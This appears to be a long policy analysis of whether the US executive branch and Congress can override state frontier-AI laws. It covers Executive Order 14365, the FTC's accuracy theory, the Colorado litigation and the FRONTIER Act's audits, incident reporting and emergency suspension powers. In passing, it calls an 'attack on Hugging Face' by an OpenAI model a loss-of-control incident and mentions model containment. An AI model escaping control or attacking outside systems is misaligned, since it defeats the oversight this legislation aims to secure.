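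"Patchwork" describes state laws on chatbots, hiring, synthetic media and training data better than it describes the 2026 rules for frontier development, which are more alike. The frontier rules could still diverge, because New York's new office may write regulations and add reporting requirements, and the changes OpenAI wants in California would not automatically apply elsewhere.

The shared threshold may be the first thing to change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. If California changed its definition and the other states kept theirs, the same model could count as a frontier model in Illinois but not in California. SB 53 directs the department to align its recommendations with any federal definition consistent with the act's purposes, so Congress could reduce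 that risk by defining a frontier model, even if it left the state laws in place.

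## Can the executive branch override state AI laws without Congress?

Congress has not overridden state AI laws, so the Trump administration has tried to weaken them through the executive branch, which has little power to do this alone. The Constitution, treaties, federal statutes, and rules that federal agencies make under powers Congress gave them can displace state law. An executive order can't do so by itself unless Congress has delegated the power behind it. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, did not free any developer from California's SB 53, which took effect three weeks later.

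The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to reconsider the cases of some Mexican prisoners because the International Court of Justice had ruled against the United States. The Supreme Court held that he could not, on his own authority, set aside Texas's limits on repeated appeals, even to meet a genuine treaty obligation.

Agencies have more power to override state law, but only as much as Congress gives them. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) cites a 1986 case, *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*, in which the Supreme Court stopped the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from overriding state rules on how telephone companies wrote off their equipment. Some who favour a lighter national approach to AI also accept this limit. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group,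 said in May 2026 that the authority to preempt state law ultimately lies with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

### Three ways federal law displaces state law

In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws the statute displaces. The FRONTIER Act's clause barring states from imposing new duties on AI developers would be an example if Congress passed the act.

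In field preemption, federal law covers a subject so completely that states cannot regulate it. Courts have read the Atomic Energy Act this way for the radiation safety of nuclear plants. A state therefore probably could not require AI systems that control a reactor's cooling to pass a state safety test, even if no federal rule mentioned AI. No federal statute covers the safety of AI models in comparable depth.

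Conflict preemption applies when it is impossible to obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. For example, federal credit rules entitle rejected loan applicants to the specific reasons why they were rejected. If a state ordered lenders to keep the reasons for AI lending decisions secret, a lender that used AI to reject an applicant would have to break one law or the other.

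### What Executive Order 14365 told agencies to do

The text in the Federal Register makes three complaints about state AI laws: that they burden companies with 50 different regimes, push ideological bias into models and regulate conduct outside the state. It gives agencies five tasks:

| Task | Who does it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Attorney general | 10 January 2026 |
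| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 |
| Issue a notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 |
| Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 |
| Consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws | FCC | Start within 90 days of Commerce's list |

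The order also tells White House advisers to draft legislation, which must not override state child safety laws. That exemption doesn't apply to the five tasks in the table, so the task force could still challenge those laws.

Commerce's list has no legal force of its own, but two of the other tasks depend on it. The list must include any law that requires models to alter "truthful outputs" or that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. The objection is that a law can be onerous and still be valid. Illinois's yearly audit may be expensive, for example, but no federal statute forbids it, and Illinois does not have to follow a president's preference for light regulation.

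There is little public sign that the list has changed anything. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year on 29 November 2026 named the order, a White House legislative framework and the FTC's proposed statement as the main attempts to override state law, but did not mention a published list.

### The task force and the Commerce Clause

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 in a memo to Justice Department staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Its members came from the department's senior offices, and it was to consult David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, about which state laws to challenge, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

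The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force can't override a state law on its own. The department has to sue, or join someone else's suit, and persuade a judge. Until then, companies must obey the state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the task force with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress itself barred states from regulating air fares.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW (*Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*) that without Congress the president has no "free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or punish states for them. His claim about punishment is stronger than his claim about lawsuits. The federal government can sue a state over its law, as it did over Arizona's immigration law in 2010, but only if the state law conflicts with a federal law or the Constitution.

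The order suggests relying on the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred from it a limit on state laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even when Congress has done nothing. It mainly forbids protectionism. For example, a court would almost certainly strike down a Colorado rule that applied to developers in San Francisco but exempted those based in Denver.

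State AI laws mostly treat local and outside companies alike, so challengers object instead to the laws' effects in other states. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a Colorado rule about how to build it could change the answers someone gets in Ohio.

The Supreme Court made this argument much harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in places like Iowa would have to rebuild their barns or lose the California market. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business in other states, but all nine justices rejected that rule.

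The producers also lost, by five votes to four, on a separate test called *Pike* balancing, under which a law fails if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Some justices in the majority thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty, and others thought the producers hadn't shown a large enough burden on interstate trade. Six of the nine justices kept the test in some form, so a challenger can still use it against an AI law.

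It would be difficult to defeat the frontier laws by arguing that they cost too much for the benefit they provide. Suppose SB 53 cost a developer $2 million a year. The state would reply that the law reduces the risk of a disaster that kills more than 50 people, and a judge would struggle to call the cost clearly excessive. The challenger would have a better case if the three states' requirements contradicted each other, but they don't appear to.

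### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies have less protection when the government requires them to disclose plain facts about what they sell. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require them to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about a service if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Lower courts have accepted other purposes, such as public health.

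Disclosure requirements on contested subjects are harder to defend. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought these reports made platforms express opinions on controversial questions.

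A developer could make a similar argument about a safety plan. To describe how it judges catastrophic risk, it has to discuss how dangerous its products might become, which is controversial. The state could answer that the plan describes the developer's own procedures and that the developer chooses its own danger thresholds. The state could more easily defend incident reports, which contain dates and facts and go confidentially to officials.

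This theory also fits badly with the rest of Trump's order. If the First Amendment bars California from requiring a disclosure, it generally bars Congress and the FCC from requiring it too. A ruling broad enough to strike down the state safety-plan requirements could prevent the federal disclosure standard that the order directs the FCC to consider.

### Broadband money

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) is a fund of about $42 billion that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The order would deny states with listed AI laws the programme's "non-deployment funds", the part that doesn't pay for building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also tells agencies to consider making other discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money.

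Congress may attach conditions to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The condition had to be clear, related to the purpose of the money, and not coercive. The drinking-age condition met these requirements because young drunk drivers were a danger on the highways and South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 per cent of its budget.

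In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found it unconstitutional for Congress to compel states to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. States that refused risked losing all their existing Medicaid money, which could exceed 10 per cent of a state's budget, a threat Chief Justice Roberts called "a gun to the head".

The BEAD money is a much smaller share of state budgets, so compulsion would be a weak objection. The money's connection to AI laws is more doubtful. The drafters seem to have anticipated this, because the order requires Commerce's notice to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects and the AI services that depend on fast networks. But SB 53's incident reports seem unlikely to slow cable-laying in rural California. States could also object that they joined the programme before anyone mentioned AI laws, since the Court in *NFIB*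 warned against surprising states with conditions after they had accepted the money.

The most serious problem is that Commerce may not have the authority to set this condition, a question that comes before any of these tests. *Dole* and *NFIB* concerned conditions that Congress had written into statutes. The BEAD statute doesn't mention state AI laws, so Commerce would have to show that its general powers over the programme let it add one. The phrase "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" leaves open the possibility that federal law doesn't allow such a condition at all.

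The order only instructs Commerce to issue a notice declaring states with onerous laws ineligible for funding, though Broadband Breakfast describes the order itself as making them ineligible. The outlet's November article does not identify any state that had lost funding.

### The FCC's part

The FCC regulates telephone, radio, television and cable services. Under the order, it must consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, which might include the reporting rules in SB 53. The FCC does not have to start until Commerce publishes its list.

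An AI model is not obviously a communications service, so the FCC would first have to find a statute that lets it regulate AI developers. It ran into a similar problem after 2018, when it gave up most of its own rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally and tried to bar states from writing replacements. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out the blanket ban on state rules because the FCC couldn't stop states from regulating where the FCC itself had no authority to regulate.

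Opponents began objecting within a week of the order. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) cites December 2025 filings by EPIC and a group of state attorneys general in an FCC proceeding about obstacles to building broadband networks. EPIC described that proceeding as an attempt to preempt state AI policy. Broadband Breakfast's November article does not report any federal disclosure standard.

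### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC produced the most developed legal argument. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The proposal was almost four months late (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

The statement's claim that AI companies have no exemption from section 5 is uncontroversial. Sayyed (2026) agrees with it and lists cases the FTC has already brought over false claims about AI products, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

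The FTC's new argument is that consumers expect an AI system to give the most accurate answer it can, so a company that secretly steers answers towards some other goal deceives them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. On this reasoning, a state law that requires such steering conflicts with section 5. The FTC's announcement (2026) used Colorado's AI Act as the example and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

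Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants. The software was trained on data from a firm that mostly hired men, so it gives women lower scores, and the developer corrects this to comply with a state law against discrimination. On the FTC's theory, the developer might have deceived an employer who expected unadjusted predictions.

Whether the correction makes the software less accurate depends on what it is supposed to predict. The original scores may better predict whom the old managers would have hired, while the corrected scores may better predict who will do the job well. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, writing with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, argues that developers always shape outputs through their choice of data and training, and that buyers generally expect a product to comply with the law.

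The FTC's own text also weakens its theory. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may avoid deceiving anyone by truthfully explaining what its model aims to do. The developer of the hiring software could tell employers that it had adjusted the scores to comply with state law. It would then obey both laws, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. So the FTC couldn't easily claim that complying with both was impossible. It would have to argue that the state law obstructs the purpose of the FTC Act, which has coexisted with state consumer protection laws for decades.

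EPIC's main reply is that an agency can't preempt state law with a policy statement. It also argues that complying with a state AI law isn't deceptive, and that a company that ignores such a law is more likely to be deceiving its customers. EPIC reads the statement as a threat to sue companies for obeying state law.

On the first point, EPIC is probably right. A policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive*. The FTC has conceded that the FTC Act contains no express preemption clause. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to a Food and Drug Administration statement that its drug-labelling rules overrode state law, partly because the agency had not let states comment on it first. The FTC did invite comments, perhaps to avoid that criticism. But since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts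 decide for themselves what a federal statute means, so even a final statement would influence them only as far as its reasoning persuaded them.

The comments did not divide neatly between supporters and opponents of state AI laws. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that some state laws raise free speech problems but urged the FTC to show restraint about its own powers. EFF (2026) argued that the FTC would violate the First Amendment if it decided which AI outputs are accurate enough.

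Even if a court accepted the whole theory, the ruling would have little effect on the frontier laws, which don't tell a developer what its model must answer. The FTC also does not object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), so this kind of challenge would not reach a model that refuses to help someone hack into a power station.

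The statement was still a proposal in late November 2026. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told Westword, a Denver newspaper, that its real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption".

### Colorado changes its law before a court can rule

Colorado passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, which play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, education and health care. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included both deliberate unequal treatment and unlawful unequal effects on a protected group. Businesses that used the systems had to assess the systems' impact every year.

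Governor Jared Polis signed the law with public reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In 2025 they postponed its effective date from February to 30 June 2026. Trump's order then cited it as an example of a law that might force models to produce false results.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI claimed that Colorado would compel speech by making the company redesign or retrain its chatbot Grok to fit the state's view of fairness. xAI also argued that the law failed *Pike* balancing, and that it regulated business far outside Colorado because it could apply to a system that affected a single resident.

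The argument about reach conflicts with *Ross*, although the Court there distinguished laws that directly regulate deals between outsiders with no connection to the state. The speech claim may have been stronger for a chatbot's written answers than for software that only scores job applicants, because a hiring score is closer to a business decision, and states have long regulated discriminatory business decisions.

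Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, and the court agreed. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring and authorising discrimination. To avoid unequal results, a developer might have to treat people differently because of their race, and the law exempted systems used to increase diversity. The department may also have chosen this claim because a 1964 civil rights statute lets the attorney general join important private suits about equal protection.

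Colorado could have replied that, since the 1970s, federal employment law has restricted hiring practices that have unjustified unequal effects. If a duty to avoid such effects were unconstitutional in itself, part of federal civil rights law might be too.

No court decided any of this. On 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued, Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the act with a narrower law based on notice and disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

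The suits probably increased the pressure on Colorado, but they weren't the only reason it retreated. The governor's doubts and the earlier delay came before xAI sued, and the June deadline would have forced legislators to decide anyway. The federal government had been in the case for only about three weeks when Colorado gave up the challenged duties, and it never had to prove that they were unlawful.

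That kind of victory is limited because, without a judgment, there is no precedent against a similar law in another state. Colorado's replacement law also did not end its conflict with the administration. Seven weeks after Polis signed it, the FTC's proposal cited the revised act as one that might lead companies to deceive consumers. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty for businesses planning how to comply.

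### Since Colorado

In August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest. This is a weaker step than the department took in Colorado, because a statement of interest gives the court the government's view without making the government a party.

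The department does not appear to have sued California, New York or Illinois over their frontier laws. It has good legal reasons to be cautious, because those laws don't dictate a model's answers and they apply equally to companies from every state. In both Colorado and Minnesota, the department supported a company that had already sued. OpenAI, one of the largest developers covered by California's SB 53, has instead asked the state to strengthen it.

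The department's priorities may also have changed. On 5 November it announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* says the new body absorbs the department's "prior AI Task Force". If that means the litigation task force, whose only job was to challenge state laws, it is now part of a group that also deals with fraud and attacks on critical infrastructure.

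States may be more willing to fight than Colorado was. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in the November elections. A developer that objects to New York's or Illinois's frontier law will also have a more immediate reason to sue once the law takes effect in January.

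## What would the bills in Congress displace, and who would regulate instead?

Republican leaders have tried since 2025 to get Congress to override state AI laws. Their first two attempts would have stopped states from enforcing those laws and put no federal rules in their place. Later proposals offered federal rules in exchange, so their sponsors had to decide which part of the government would enforce those rules.

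### Two attempts in 2025

The House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). The moratorium would have freed developers from most state AI rules for ten years without imposing any federal duties on them. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Cruz, abandoned it, and then proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium. The amendment passed 99 to 1 in July 2025, with Cruz voting for it.

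House Republican leaders tried again that November, when they considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, an annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, dates the first reports to 17 November and President Trump's public support to the next day. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described the language as aimed at states' enforcement of their AI laws.

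Trump called for "one Federal Standard", which suggests that federal rules would replace state ones. Opponents in Congress expected something closer to the first attempt, and in a letter of 26 November they warned congressional leaders against reintroducing "a sweeping moratorium" (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). Republicans then dropped the proposal from the defence bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

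### The White House framework and two Senate bills

The White House offered more in return in the legislative framework it published on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to protect children, shield consumers from scams and higher energy costs, and let people stop others from using AI copies of their voice or likeness. It also asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws, decide where companies build data centres, and control how their own agencies use AI.

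None of the protections Lennett lists concerns catastrophic risk. The framework also opposed creating a federal body to write rules for AI in general, relying instead on existing regulators and industry-led standards. The Food and Drug Administration could oversee AI in a medical device, for example. But no existing agency regulates the risk that a general-purpose model will help someone make a weapon, so the framework might have removed state rules on that risk without replacing them.

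Blackburn's proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, also combined preemption with federal protections for children and creators. According to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, its federal oversight of frontier models would rely mainly on evaluations triggered by a model's capabilities. The law firm noted that Blackburn had not formally introduced the bill, which the firm thought unlikely to advance in its current form.

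Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which he introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for temporary waivers from federal regulations that hold up their products. It would not override state AI laws or create a safety regime for frontier developers.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group.

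The draft would set federal requirements on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people used them, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

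A state could therefore have kept a rule on using AI to sort job applications, but not its frontier safety law. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office also said the draft would displace California's AB 2013, on training data, and parts of SB 942, on marking synthetic content.

Opponents objected mainly to the preemption clause. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned a floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that the technology industry would use the clause to challenge other state measures in court, Broadband Breakfast reports. They had reason to worry, because "development" and "use" overlap. A rule that a chatbot must not encourage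 self-harm regulates its use, but a developer might have to retrain the model to comply.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In Transformer's view, the breadth of the preemption clause left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills, partly because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight committees.

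### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier safety as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Two other Republicans and two other Democrats joined them, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts them into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it:

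| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; get a yearly compliance audit; report regularly on risks from internal use; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed auditor, which reports at least every six months |

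Suppose a start-up has earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion of its investors' money. The bill would require it to have a safety plan, but the state laws would not, because they exempt developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. This official could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. So if developers learned to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing, the model could fall outside the act until Congress amended it.

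The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety plans, whereas the state laws let developers choose their own danger thresholds. For the largest developers, it would also add a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization, which must judge whether the plan and safeguards are adequate. The yearly audit of large developers is more limited and, as in Illinois, mostly checks whether a company followed its own plan.

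The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to apply because competent auditors could disagree about, for example, whether faster medical research outweighs a small chance that someone uses the model to start an epidemic. The developer has 14 days to respond to the auditor's recommendations, and the auditor then gives an opinion on the response. No clause directly orders the developer to follow the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules must deal with "circumstances mandating corrective action".

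The auditor must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it finds that a model's failings pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

The FRONTIER Act would count any "loss of control" of a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. The bill does not define the phrase, but OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, whereas California's SB 53 did not cover it. A duty to report escapes would not itself prevent them. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models.

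Most violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. If Heron's developer reported an incident 30 days late, it could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports.

The states would keep a role in enforcement, but if the Justice Department sued over the same violation, a judge would have to pause the state's case. The state could resume it only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution, so a lenient Justice Department could perhaps block the state's case by suing and settling for a small sum.

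### What changed between June and July

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Those on three subjects related to catastrophic risk |
| Length of preemption | Three years unless renewed | No end date |
| Who licenses auditors | CAISI, moved out of NIST but still in the Commerce Department | The new Under Secretary |
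| Money for CAISI | $300 million over three years | None; the bill doesn't mention CAISI |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

The $300 million figure comes from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) and is consistent with Transformer's figure of $100 million a year.

The preemption proposal became narrower in July, but also permanent unless Congress repealed it. At the 1 December panel, Doug Fiefia was still criticising a three-year limit, which was in the June draft but is not in H.R. 9925. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to Keith. His objection applies even more strongly to a ban with no end date.

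The loss of whistleblower protection may matter less than it seems, because California's and Illinois's rules against retaliation would probably survive. Retaliation is not among the three displaced subjects.

### Who could order a model offline

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that it was adequate. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless renewed.

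This procedure responds to a problem that the Institute for Law & AI identified in the Fable episode, when Commerce acted on legally questionable authority and gave Anthropic no due process. Under the bill, Anthropic could have demanded the evidence, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

Anthropic still could not have asked a judge to lift the order in time, because the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one is issued, except on constitutional grounds. The 2026 controls lasted 18 days, within the 45 the bill allows.

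The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop the Defense Department or the NSA from blocking a release for that reason. The clause might also cover an informal request like the one that limited the release of GPT-5.6, since it applies to "any action" with the purpose or effect of restricting a model.

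An administration could try to avoid the procedure by giving another reason for its action. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic cited a regulation about foreign military intelligence, and the supply-chain-risk designation came from a contract dispute. Courts would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the real reason.

### What Section 9(b) would displace

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification related to that risk, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office identifies California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the provision's targets.

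The word "new" could cause a dispute. A state might argue that the clause leaves in place duties that existed before Congress passed the act. A developer could reply that the clause also covers enforcement, which would make little sense if existing laws stayed in force, and could cite the sponsors' summary. The developer probably has the better argument, but Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting the word.

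The savings clauses keep four kinds of state law:

- general laws that don't target AI developers;
- rules for companies and people who use AI systems, as long as they impose no obligations on developers about building, testing or releasing models;
- laws that protect minors from harm;
- rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

The exemption for general laws would probably let California continue its public-nuisance suit against OpenAI. A state might also be able to require developers to isolate dangerous tests from the internet, because that requirement concerns safety rather than disclosure, audits or incident reports. The June draft would have blocked such a requirement for three years because the requirement specifically regulates development.

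On incident reporting, though, the bill would override state rules in areas that the replacement federal rules don't cover. The clause applies to reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting them to frontier models, and it counts anyone who trains a model for internal use as a developer. Suppose a state required hospitals to report failures of diagnostic models they had trained themselves. Training those models would take far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the hospitals would have no federal duty to report, but Section 9(b) might still override the state's rule.

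Section 9 would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents, and developers would have a year to publish their safety plans. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California might have to stop enforcing its reporting deadline that day, even though the federal reporting system might not open until late August.

### Trahan's floor, applied to three state rules

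On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of changes that would make Section 9(b) a minimum standard, leaving more protective state laws in place. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that her new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosures for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She has not released the full text.

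If the rest of the bill stayed as it is, three existing state rules would fare as follows:

| State rule | Ten-year moratorium, as in 2025 | Ceiling, as in the July bill | Floor, as in Trahan's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents | Suspended; no federal deadline | Displaced by the federal 72 hours | Displaced by the federal 72 hours, because 15 days is weaker |
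| Illinois's yearly independent audit, from 2028 | Suspended; no federal audit | Displaced by a similar federal audit | Unclear, because neither audit is plainly stronger |
| California's training-data disclosure (AB 2013) | Suspended; no federal disclosure | Probably survives, because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk | Probably survives |

The ceiling and the floor give the same result for California's current deadline because the federal deadline is stricter. If California later shortened its deadline to 24 hours, the ceiling would forbid the change, but the floor would allow it. Heron's developer would then have to report an incident discovered at 9 a.m. on Monday to California by Tuesday morning and to the Under Secretary by Thursday morning. So the choice between a ceiling and a floor matters most for rules that states have not yet written, such as the amendments to SB 53 that OpenAI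 requested.

The Illinois audit is harder to classify. The federal audit would copy many of its features but use a different test of size. It would cover the start-up with $60 million in revenue, which Illinois exempts, but not a developer that earned $600 million a year and had spent less than $1 billion on AI development in three years, which Illinois would cover.

### Who decides which rule is more protective?

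If the final text of Trahan's bill doesn't name anyone to compare federal and state requirements, the courts will have to do it. A developer could refuse to commission the Illinois audit and, if the state sued, argue that the federal audit was at least as protective. Judges in different states might disagree, and developers could wait years for a consistent answer.

Congress could instead define the term. Federal medical-privacy rules under HIPAA let "more stringent" state laws stand, and they list what counts as more stringent, such as giving patients greater access to their own records. A similar list for AI might count a shorter reporting deadline or wider coverage as more protective. Congress would also have to decide whether to compare single rules or whole laws, because California's law has a weaker reporting deadline than the federal bill but protects whistleblowers, which the bill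 does not.

An agency could also make the comparison. Under the Clean Air Act, California may set its own vehicle emission standards if the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. The state's standards must be at least as protective "in the aggregate" as the federal ones. The first Trump administration withdrew one of these waivers in 2019 and the Biden administration restored it in 2022, though California's case had hardly changed.

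The Commerce Department, which would house the proposed Under Secretary, would be the obvious agency to administer a federal floor for AI. But Executive Order 14365 told Commerce to list "onerous" state AI laws. If Commerce considered an audit requirement onerous, it might be reluctant to call it protective, so the floor could block stricter state laws much as a ceiling would.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center prefers a simpler arrangement in which Congress passes a strong law and leaves direct conflicts with state law to ordinary conflict preemption, Keith reports. A developer facing both a 72-hour and a 24-hour reporting deadline could meet both by reporting within 24 hours, so both would still apply and no judge would have to decide which was more protective.

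### Which federal body would take over

The preemption debate is partly about which body would replace the states. The June draft would have made CAISI close to a regulator, with more than six times its current budget. A legislator who trusted CAISI's specialists could have seen that as a fair exchange for giving up three years of state law.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the same legislator would have to trust the Commerce Secretary, who would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote and have the final say on emergency orders. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but may ignore the advice. Licensed private auditors would assess the models, and the bill gives neither CAISI nor the NSA a role in those assessments. Both agencies could continue their voluntary testing under existing agreements and the June order.

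The bill also authorises no general funding for the Under Secretary's office. It provides for fees, but only to cover the cost of registering large developers. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its own law before Congress provides money and staff for the federal office meant to take over.

A separate House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would strengthen CAISI. According to Transformer, it would write CAISI's duties into law, increase its funding to $20 million and require a study of whether to move it out of NIST and whether it needs more authority and money. Members of the House Science Committee wanted closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule barred the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

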